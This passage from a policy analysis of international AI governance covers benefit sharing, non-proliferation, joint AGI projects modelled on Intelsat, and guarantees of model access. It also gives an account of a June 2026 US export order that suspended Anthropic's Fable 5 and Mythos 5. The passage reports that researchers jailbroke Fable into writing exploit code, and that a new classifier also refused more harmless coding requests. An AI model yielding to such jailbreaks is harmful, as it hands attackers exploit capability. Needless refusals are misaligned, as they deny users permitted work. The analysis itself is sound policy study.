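Clare and colleagues describe five problems that could affect any of these schemes. One is that the market may spread AI anyway, making benefit sharing redundant. They calculate that moderate use of a leading model, a million tokens (pieces of words) in and a million out, cost about $18 a month in early 2025. That was about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast. Members would therefore do better to offer what the market does not sell to poorer countries, such as heavily subsidised large-scale use, reliable electricity and internet connections, or models that companies keep off the market.

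Benefit sharing may also be politically intractable, because it requires governments and companies to take expensive steps that are often against their interests. Recipients who remember unmet aid targets will doubt new promises. Even willing donors would have to decide whether to divide the benefits equally between countries or by population, and whom to trust with them where institutions are weak. Clare and colleagues suggest that donors start now with cheap and safe measures, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, while a dedicated forum, perhaps at the UN, discusses more ambitious ones. The early measures could build a record of kept promises, but they would be too small to persuade recipients to accept much restraint.

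Sharing powerful technology can be dangerous because recipients might use it for surveillance or to develop weapons, and better-equipped developers might start competing at the frontier. Clare and colleagues accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits. They suggest that developers keep models on their own computers and limit how far users can modify them, and that cloud companies check whether customers are using shared computing power to train risky models. Controls built into the chips might also help, but engineers do not yet know how well they would work.

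Leading states also have other geopolitical goals. They guard AI most closely when it is strategically valuable, so they may become less willing to share it just as the offer becomes more attractive. They can partly solve this problem by choosing benefits that also serve their own interests. American subsidies for AI exports, for example, help poorer countries buy AI and help American companies compete with Chinese ones. Clare and colleagues add that diverting scarce chips to other countries might slow progress at the frontier. This objection would be weaker in a consolidation regime, because its members fear that progress.

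The fifth problem is coercion, since a giver could use a recipient's dependence to demand concessions. A recipient that had planned around the benefits could also end up worse off if the giver withdrew them. Strict conditions can also keep recipients from developing their own skills. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which supported green projects in developing countries, restrictive intellectual property terms made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology. Clare and colleagues think benefit sharing will probably need mechanisms that commit givers to their promises and hold them accountable.

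A ban on developing competing models is one of the conditions that cause concern, but a consolidation regime cannot drop it because the ban is the purpose of the offer. The regime could instead specify the restraint it requires and forbid those providing the benefits from demanding anything more, such as votes at the UN or exclusive use of one company's cloud.

Making sharing less dangerous tends to make coercion easier. O'Keefe wants benefits that strengthen recipients but that they lose if they leave the agreement. But a provider that can cut off a state for breaking the rules can usually cut off a compliant state too.

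### Can a state use AI without learning to build it?

A country can run a light-water reactor on imported fuel without being able to enrich uranium. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, ask whether countries could similarly enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology itself or its most dangerous inputs. If they can't, they would be unlikely to tolerate the economic costs of a ban on such transfers.

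It is hard to supply chips only for running models, because the same data-centre chips can also train them. O'Keefe considers the wide range of harmless uses for AI chips the most glaring difference between them and highly enriched uranium. Suppliers might sell chips with a built-in limit on how many can exchange data at high speed, which is one of the features Belfield lists for his agreement. A small group of such chips could still run many models, whereas developers usually train a frontier model on thousands of closely connected chips. But a state might train more slowly on fewer chips, or learn to spread the work across distant ones. Belfield concedes that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if distributed training or algorithms improved significantly.

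Running models can also help a state build better ones. Clare and colleagues note that models do better at mathematics and reasoning when they use more computing power to answer a question, and that developers can use a powerful model to generate training data for the next one. A large supply of chips for running models could therefore support a frontier programme even if nobody used those chips for training.

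Narrow models do better on this test. A hospital can use a model that reads scans without learning how to build a general-purpose one. But narrow models can be dangerous in other ways. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The members could offer weather forecasts and medical diagnosis much more safely than tools for designing molecules. They would still have to offer something else to a government that wants AI for its whole economy or its armed forces.

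An older general-purpose model would be useful for many more things, and the leader would have had time to find its dangers. The leader would also stay ahead, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. The difficulty is deciding how long to wait before sharing a model. If the leader has reached its tenth generation of models and anyone can download the equivalent of the eighth, the seventh would be worthless as an inducement, and the ninth would be worth having but is the closest to the frontier. In early 2025, according to Clare and colleagues, the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones, which left little room for an offer between the two.

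The supplier's influence over the recipient also depends on what it transfers. A supplier that hands over model weights loses that influence. Supplying chips preserves some of it, as supplying reactor fuel does, because the recipient needs new ones to keep up. Hosting the model gives the supplier the most control, if the two sides can agree on terms of access that the recipient trusts.

Even a careful supplier would find it harder to judge which AI models are safe to share than which nuclear materials are. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a power station or a bomb. AI regulators use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to what a model can do, but Belfield notes that people often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it. A supplier could therefore share a model that appeared safe and later learn that it was not.

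### Why non-proliferation may suit AI less well than nuclear weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three ways for states to control a dangerous technology by agreement. In the first, which they call "NPT+", a small club of powerful states keeps the technology and agrees on norms for its use, while other states receive economic compensation. In the second, all states accept verifiable limits on development. In the third, an international body has a monopoly on the technology, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for nuclear energy.

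They consider non-proliferation the only one of these with a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. It requires less trust between major powers than the alternatives, because those powers do not have to inspect one another's programmes or give up their own. Exporters can restrict sales without the buyers' consent. A single violation also does less damage, since the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

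AI would in some respects be harder to contain than nuclear material, which only specialists handle. Ordinary people use AI every day, and software is easy to copy and steal. Only a few companies make advanced chips, which partly compensates for this as long as frontier AI continues to need those chips. But companies that want to sell the technology and countries that cannot buy it will press governments to loosen the restrictions. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict system of export controls against the Soviet bloc, with a weaker one.

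A more serious doubt is whether the club's own members would stop racing. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, an extra warhead was worth relatively little, and they eventually agreed to limit their arsenals. AI may not reach a point where further advances matter so little. If each advance continues to bring a large advantage, members will keep taking risks to get the next one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that limiting the number of racers would then reduce the danger without removing it. Non-proliferation could be enough if developers learn to align some class of systems reliably and riskier systems are only slightly more capable, but nobody knows which of these two cases is more likely.

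Partial restrictions could also backfire, because a state with limited computing power that faces a serious threat may neglect safety to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a regime like the NPT might therefore have to offer security guarantees as well as economic benefits, so that excluded states worry less about falling behind.

Verified limits would also apply to the club, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The major powers did sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but nuclear weapons were a better deterrent than biological ones. The convention also has no provisions for verification, which the signatories thought impossible.

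A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, because inspectors could focus on preventing others from obtaining essential inputs such as chips. But a state or group of states might take control of the body that held the monopoly, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect developing countries to be especially wary. They conclude that it is too early to tell which of the three approaches would be most feasible for AI.

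Under an NPT for AI, the members would need to compensate only the states outside the club, whereas under a monopoly they would also have to compensate any major power that gave up its own programme.

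## Would a share in a multinational AGI project be worth giving up a national one?

A state that gives up its own programme could receive a share of a joint one in return. It would then have a vote in the project, a claim on the profits and perhaps some of the project's computers on its own territory. The offers described so far would mostly leave the state relying on someone else's promise.

Lewis Ho and colleagues outlined an early version of such a project, the Frontier AI Collaborative, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Governments and companies would work together to develop or buy advanced AI and help poorer countries use it. They meant it mainly to widen access to AI rather than to limit who builds it. Later designs focus more on who would own and control the result.

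### Four designs

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a monopoly, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), that any state could join if it enforced a moratorium on other developers at home. The work would take place in one secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. They set no voting rule and say they do not address whether such a moratorium is politically feasible or which laws would enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoriums and later turning them into a treaty.

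Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, developed the idea with co-authors in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Under this plan, countries would first pass laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then create an international body to set limits on AI and a joint laboratory to work within them. The plan gives governments a clearer order of steps than MAGIC does, but it depends just as much on the leading powers wanting to stop.

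Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project led by democracies in much more detail. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many specifics to be wrong. The nine founding countries would be the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI.

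The United States would hold 52% of the equity in this project and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission or attacked a member. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. A country in good standing could also trade in AI products and pay to use some of the project's models without becoming a member, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries out of AI-related trade.

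*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", middle powers with substantial AI talent and computing power, build frontier models together without the United States or China. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes shares in companies instead of seats in a multinational project. One or more corporations would develop AGI within a framework set by government, and investors around the world could buy their stock. Stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation would make the shares safer to hold. Bostrom considers the model very imperfect, but more practical and inclusive than an intergovernmental project, especially if AGI arrives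 soon.

| | MAGIC | Project led by democracies | Middle-power partnership | Shares in companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that enforces the moratorium | Nine founders, plus states and companies that buy in | Middle powers, without the United States or China | Anyone who buys shares |
| Votes | No rule given | By equity, but only for governments | No rule given, though decisions should be quick | Shareholders vote and governments regulate |
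| Owner of the models | The consortium, by implication | The project | For the founders to settle | The companies |
| Gains | Equitable shares for all members | Profits by investment, with 10% of equity reserved for countries in good standing | Licences, possibly in proportion to contributions | Returns to shareholders |
| Other developers | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Need permission above 10^27 FLOP | No restriction | No general ban |

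Only the first two designs would consolidate frontier development. The middle-power partnership would add a frontier project to the existing ones, so it is better understood as an alternative for states that dislike what the leader offers. Open investment could accompany a ban on other projects, but Bostrom leaves open whether there would be further international agreements. A state can already buy shares in many AI companies without promising anything in return, so shares would induce states to join only if members got them on better terms than outsiders.

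### What Intelsat offered its members

Forethought bases its project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States came to share a technology it could have deployed alone. President Kennedy announced the system in May 1961, in the same speech that proposed the moon landing. He wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. His administration also wanted to prevent AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private system that would mostly serve rich countries.

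In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to set up a satellite communications system with other countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The countries agreed on interim terms in August 1964.

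The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) assigned each of 19 prospective members a quota, which determined its votes, its share of the satellites and its part of an estimated $200 million in costs. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the agreement's quotas add up to 100% only with 61.0%. Later members could take no more than 17% in total, and the original members' quotas would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

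The other members could never outvote the United States, which could decide routine matters alone if members failed to agree unanimously. It needed allies with another 12.5 percentage points of the vote for 14 kinds of important decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so it needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the extra requirement fell to the 8.5 points those three countries held.

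Members also received technical knowledge, though less than Forethought's summary suggests. They could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only for equipment in the joint system. The arrangement excluded rockets, which were closely related to missiles. When bids were equally good, Intelsat would try to spread contracts among members according to their quotas. COMSAT, the largest shareholder, also managed the project from day to day.

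In return for accepting American dominance, the Europeans got a commitment to renegotiate. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973, capped each governor at 40% of the votes on Intelsat's board. Important decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all the governors except three, however many votes they had. A board of 20 could therefore overrule the United States if 17 governors agreed. A separate assembly gave every country one vote, and COMSAT lost its role as manager by 1979.

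This is encouraging for a state considering a minority share, because the leader renegotiated and gave up power, though about three years later than the 1964 agreement planned. But both sides had expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought notes that if the leader's dominance grows instead, it may be less willing to give up later influence in return for early control. A lead in AI could grow quickly if AI systems speed up AI research.

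### The countries that stayed out of Intelsat

Intelsat attracted many countries besides its founders. The UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964) lists Algeria, Ghana, India, Indonesia and Iran among those that eventually signed the accompanying agreement. These countries got international connections at the same rates as everyone else without having to build satellites.

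The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communication was domestic, so it had little need for an international system, and a quota based on international telephone traffic would have given it few votes. It had also launched its own communications satellite in 1965 and could do without the American ones. It proposed its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with its allies in 1971. Intersputnik gave each member one vote, a more equal arrangement than Intelsat's, but it remained small.

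Intelsat's near-monopoly depended less on the treaty than on American rockets. The preamble of the 1964 agreement refers to a "single" global system, but no article forbids members from building others. In 1965 the White House prohibited launches of other communications satellites from the United States, and Western Europe had no suitable rocket. The United States did launch the Symphonie satellite for France and West Germany in 1974, on condition that they used it only for experiments. Europe's own Ariane rocket first flew in 1979, and a European regional satellite system followed in the 1980s. A consolidation regime that relied on control of chips might weaken in the same way once other states could make their own.

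Intelsat also left out the most sensitive uses. Armed forces built separate satellite networks, so a government could join without sharing or giving up its military communications. Forethought acknowledges that AGI will matter much more to armed forces, and thinks a small group that already shares secrets could still manage a joint project. But AGI's military importance makes Intelsat a weaker precedent for larger groups. Intelsat's members invested together in something most of them could not have built, whereas members of a consolidation regime would also have to agree not to build their own AGI later.

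### What a seat adds to a promise

A state with its own engineers in a joint project is more likely to find out if the leader has trained a better model and withheld it than a state that has only a promise of access to future models. It can then complain before the gap grows. In the participation condition, this raises q, the probability that the state receives what it joined for.

A seat also lets a member influence what the project builds. In Forethought's design, other founders would help decide when to deploy a model and have a say in the principles the AI follows, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. Abecassis and colleagues argue that joint ownership makes it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else, because the owners have different interests. A single government running a national project faces few such constraints at home.

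Staff who work in a joint project acquire skills they could use at home if the arrangement collapsed. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard's ability to resume the race makes the leader keep to the agreement, and a workforce with frontier experience would help a member preserve that ability.

These advantages depend on how open the project is to its own members. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC's scientists to work in separate compartments and sign non-compete clauses, and want research vetted before it is shared with scientists from member states. They expect governments to join for the economic benefits and greater safety, even without access to the internal research. A member state would then have a seat in the project but see little of its work, and its scientists could not legally do similar work after returning home.

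A seat also costs money. The small state in the earlier example refused to join at q = 0.6 and gained only 1 unit by joining at q = 0.8. If a seat raises q from 0.6 to 0.8 but requires the state to contribute more than 1 unit to the project, it will still refuse.

Britain once put much of its own nuclear programme into a joint one. In 1943 it sent leading scientists to join the American bomb project, under an agreement that the two countries would not use the weapon against others without each other's consent. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended most of it with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Britain couldn't stop the United States from shutting it out, even though British scientists had worked inside the laboratory and knew a great deal about the bomb. Britain then used some of what they had learned to build its own bomb, which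 it tested in 1952, so it didn't have to start from nothing.

### How much the minority's votes would be worth

Forethought's proposal would let the United States make ordinary decisions with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing.

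The two-thirds rule may protect the other members less than it appears to, because the 23% of equity for other investors would go on sale in stages. Before any of it was sold, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds threshold alone if unsold shares did not count. It could also do so if companies bought nearly all of the 23%, because companies cannot vote. The only real check on the United States would then be the requirement for six founders to agree. That requirement appears in Forethought's main proposal but not in the draft treaty in the appendix, which mentions only a two-thirds share of the votes.

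A government would therefore want the founders' separate vote written into the treaty itself. It would also want to know who can start or pause a training run. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include this, although approving a policy that ties safety measures to the AI's capabilities would take two-thirds of the votes. If that policy were vague, the American majority could decide how to apply it.

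The other members could not force the United States to do anything on the list either, because even voting together they would have at most 48% of the vote. Their influence would come mainly from refusing to agree, as it did in Intelsat's early years. A minority veto is useful for stopping a dangerous deployment, but less useful to a member that wants the project to share more technology or spend more on safety.

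### The machines on the host's territory

Votes matter only if the host continues to respect them. Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every founding government would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

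Forethought proposes these safeguards because the United States might take full control after the project creates AGI. But the host could keep other members' officials out of a data centre, disconnect it from outside signals and look for a way around the switch. Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use, because chips must decrypt the weights to run the model. The host would physically hold those chips, so it would have the best chance of extracting a copy. Engineers can make this harder, but a member would have to trust that the protection could withstand the host's intelligence services.

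If each of the nine founding governments could use an effective kill switch alone, any of them could stop the project during a trade dispute. Requiring several of them to agree would make the switch harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency.

Keeping half of the computers outside the United States would give the other members something to fall back on, but only if those computers could run the latest model without American staff, software or replacement chips. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries for a similar reason. A member might reasonably value working computers on its own territory more than a few extra percentage points of the vote.

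### Bureaucracy and leaks

Forethought itself worries that a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions that lead to an AI takeover. Abecassis and colleagues blame slow consensus for hampering some earlier international projects, and recommend that governments supervise their partnership but leave its managers free to act quickly. Intelsat's record is fairly reassuring. It launched its first satellite in April 1965, less than a year after the agreement, and reached global coverage in 1969, about two years later than planned. But COMSAT had ordered that first satellite before the agreement, and Intelsat's members did not have to decide whether a new system might escape human control.

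More participants also mean more places from which secrets could leak. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that preventing a multilateral project's technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this might be a reason to reject the idea altogether. Hausenloy and colleagues answer this kind of worry by noting that the American military kept the nature of the wartime bomb project secret although some 130,000 people worked on it. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to Soviet intelligence.

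National projects leak too, and replacing several of them with one joint project would leave fewer places to guard. Forethought expects a government-backed project to have better security than private companies, though a multinational project would be harder to secure than a purely American one because it would have more participants. The strictest security would also limit what members can see, and that access was one of their main reasons for wanting to join.

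### China as a member

MAGIC would admit China as a leading member, which might end the most important race but would give an authoritarian government influence over the only frontier project. Forethought would invite China to join but not as a founder, because it presumes the United States would refuse to accept that. To make China more likely to join, it would also leave Taiwan out of the founding group but let it apply later, even though Taiwan's chip industry gives it at least as much leverage as the proposed founders have.

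Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies partly because the members would demand checks on one another. It also thinks a coalition is less likely than a single democracy to turn authoritarian, but it accepts that excluding China could lead to racing or conflict. It considers a project led by the United Nations more legitimate but less feasible, and a Security Council veto could paralyse such a project.

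China could buy at most the 23% open to outside investors, on top of its part of the reserve for countries in good standing. In return for closing its frontier programme, it would get a smaller vote than the United States and no founder's veto. A rival could reasonably demand more control. Intelsat is not evidence that a minority share would satisfy a rival, since the Soviet Union never accepted one.

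### Why the leader would share ownership

The United States could try to build AGI alone, so a joint project has to offer it something as well. Forethought suggests that partners could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment. They could also threaten to withhold that equipment, close their markets to American AI or start their own programme. Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies agree on a position before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did in the 1960s.

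Partners have more leverage in AI than they had in satellites. The United States had most of the technology it needed for satellites, but American AI companies now depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Forethought thinks this dependence makes a joint project more attractive to Washington but could slow the negotiations, because each partner can hold out for better terms.

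Much would depend on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will be about as important as electricity or the internet, Forethought expects them to care most about sharing costs. If they expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, they would accept much higher costs, and other countries' threats would be more believable because those countries would fear losing all their power. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if leaders expect such rapid improvement, but that they are less likely to expect it. That expectation would also make control of the project more valuable to American leaders, who might then be less willing to share it.

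### Which states would accept a minority share?

States with no realistic prospect of a frontier programme would give up little. In Forethought's design, however, they could receive many of the benefits just by remaining in good standing. Suppose 190 countries qualify for the reserved 10% of equity, half of which is divided equally and half by population. A country with 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would get roughly 0.08%. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, that country would receive about $760 million, or $9.50 per person. Buying more equity would bring a larger share and a vote, but some of these governments would have better uses for the money.

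Access to frontier chips might persuade outside states to join even if a share in the project would not. Forethought lists the right to buy these chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or better, as a members-only benefit. A state that wants to host data centres would then have to join to keep that business.

Countries that depend on American protection and contribute to the chip supply chain have the strongest reason to accept a share. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have no leading frontier developer, so they would not have to close one. If the alternative is an American project in which they have no votes, even a small share of control is an improvement. They would lose some sales to countries outside the regime, but they could use their exports to bargain for compensation.

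For larger middle powers, the main uncertainty is the cost of reaching the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. A group that included Britain, Germany and Japan could afford its own project at those prices, and the European Union has already committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. But Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable and cite forecasts of clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight smaller founders would owe $150 billion of that for their 15%, an average of about $19 billion each.

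The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues favour would start far behind the United States in computing power. By their figures, the other G7 countries had AI computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. They argue that better algorithms and a focus on reliability could make up for some of this gap. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to the United States, and citations reflect past work, so it is a better guide to whom these countries might recruit than to whom they already have.

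The partnership would also rely at first on chips from American companies. Washington could restrict their sale, especially if it was trying to confine frontier development to its own project. Middle powers might therefore gain more from using their project as a threat to get better terms in a joint one than from keeping it as a permanent alternative. The leader would take that threat seriously only if the project had enough researchers, computers and electricity, and a government that joined the leader's project too early would lose the chance to assemble them.

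## Can access to the strongest models be guaranteed?

A state that closes its frontier programme, or never starts one, may want a guarantee that it can keep using the leader's best models. The leader could provide this access in four ways, listed in the table from least to most secure for the receiver.

| Form of access | Who can monitor use | Who can restrict or end it | Effect on the spread of dangerous capabilities |
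|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted abroad | The provider | The provider or its government, at any moment | Smallest, because the provider keeps the weights and can refuse harmful requests |
| Run in the receiver's own data centres | Whoever operates the machines | The provider can withhold updates, and the receiver can seize the machines | Adds a place from which someone could copy the weights |
| Weights in escrow | The provider until release, then only the receiver | The escrow agent before release, nobody else afterwards | None until release, then the same as a handover |
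| Weights handed over | Only the receiver | Only the receiver | Largest, because the receiver can remove safeguards and pass on copies |

Most people who use a closed frontier model today have hosted access, meaning they send requests over the internet and the provider's computers return the answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights of closed American models stay in the United States while people abroad use the models. The provider can log requests, refuse dangerous ones, slow the service or suspend a customer.

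A commercial contract does little to protect the customer. According to Solicitors Journal (2026), AI companies often reserve the right to suspend service when the law requires it and treat a government order as force majeure, an outside event that excuses them from providing the service. The customer usually still has to pay. Large customers can negotiate for notice or a lower fee, but they cannot expect a company to break its own country's law.

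If the provider installed the model in the receiver's own data centres, the receiving government could try to keep it running during a dispute. The provider would have to trust that government not to copy the weights, though it could make copying harder with encryption and sealed hardware. But the receiver would still depend on foreign updates and chips, and American law can restrict how it uses chips it already has. The US chip rule of November 2026 also covers foreign data centres with advanced American chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. These data centres need American authorisation before they start to provide companies based in China and certain other countries with computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. The Commerce Department previously advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, according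 to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Software suppliers commonly deposit their source code with a neutral escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI leader could similarly deposit encrypted model weights, which the agent would release to a state that was complying with the regime if the leader cut off its access. The leader would have less reason to cut a state off, because it would lose control of the weights by doing so. The agent would need to hold the decryption keys somewhere the leader could not seize them, and the state would need enough chips to run the model.

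Sending the weights to a foreign agent could require an export licence. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a January 2025 US rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country. Officials would normally have refused licences for countries outside a favoured list. The Commerce Department later said it would not enforce the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the department formally removed this control in November 2026. A later administration could reinstate it.

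### Access that is safe to give is unsafe to rely on

The leader can safely give other states hosted access because it can take that access back. If a recipient uses the model to attack its neighbours or to help a secret AI programme, the provider can cut off access within minutes. But the provider can just as easily cut off a recipient that has done nothing wrong, perhaps because the provider's government wants a concession on trade. This risk lowers q in the participation condition, the probability that the members keep their promise. The danger is greatest for a state that has closed its own programme, because it has nothing to fall back on.

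Giving a state a model's weights would secure its access to that model but create a risk for everyone else. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can usually train those refusals away. Thieves could also steal the weights from a government that means no harm.

One compromise would separate the power to suspend access from the power to end it. The provider could suspend service for a few weeks in an emergency, but a panel of other members would have to approve anything longer. A compliant state could survive a short interruption more easily than an indefinite one. The panel might still be wrong or slow, and a leader that thought the danger was real would be reluctant to restore access on the panel's orders. The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly access can be suspended, and with how little explanation.

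### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find and fix flaws in software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models available.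 Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work. When it tested weaker models, many found the same flaws, and every one it tried could write the same code. The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence before the shutdown, so outsiders have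 mostly the company's account, and the company had an interest in playing down the problem.

The order may not have been aimed specifically at foreigners. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable and used export controls because they were the tool available. For a state that relies on hosted access, the motive makes little immediate difference. A guarantee that covered only hostile cut-offs would not have helped in June, when the government cited a safety problem and American customers lost access too.

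On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations in the United States. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

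Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models had returned, but foreign institutions waited much longer for Mythos. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May. They then argued for months over the type and scope of that access, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

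Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive the new version either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos and had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, quotes a British government source who said officials feared that this was a sign of things to come. Britain would have needed a promise about when it would get each new version, because a promise never to withdraw a model would not have covered one the institute never received.

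### Limits without an order

A government can also restrict access informally. In late June, at Washington's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The model had never been on general sale, so no customer abroad could claim to have lost access to it.

Companies also set their own limits. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to be its first to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. In September 2026 it announced that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, although OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for some users. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI* (Sfrijan, 2026)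 reports that ENISA has also had access to Astra. A defence agency with access to a model could still find that it refuses the work the agency needs, so a guarantee would have to specify functions as well as models.

### How Europe and Canada reacted

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the week after the order. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that his country would not buy models from companies that could "flip the switch" overnight. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* quotes her as saying that both sides had an interest in Europeans being able to use the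 best models safely.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that the Commission's spokesman insisted emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. But the Commission also had to ask Washington for help, because an agreement with Anthropic alone would not have been enough. By 25 June it had held talks with the White House about access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

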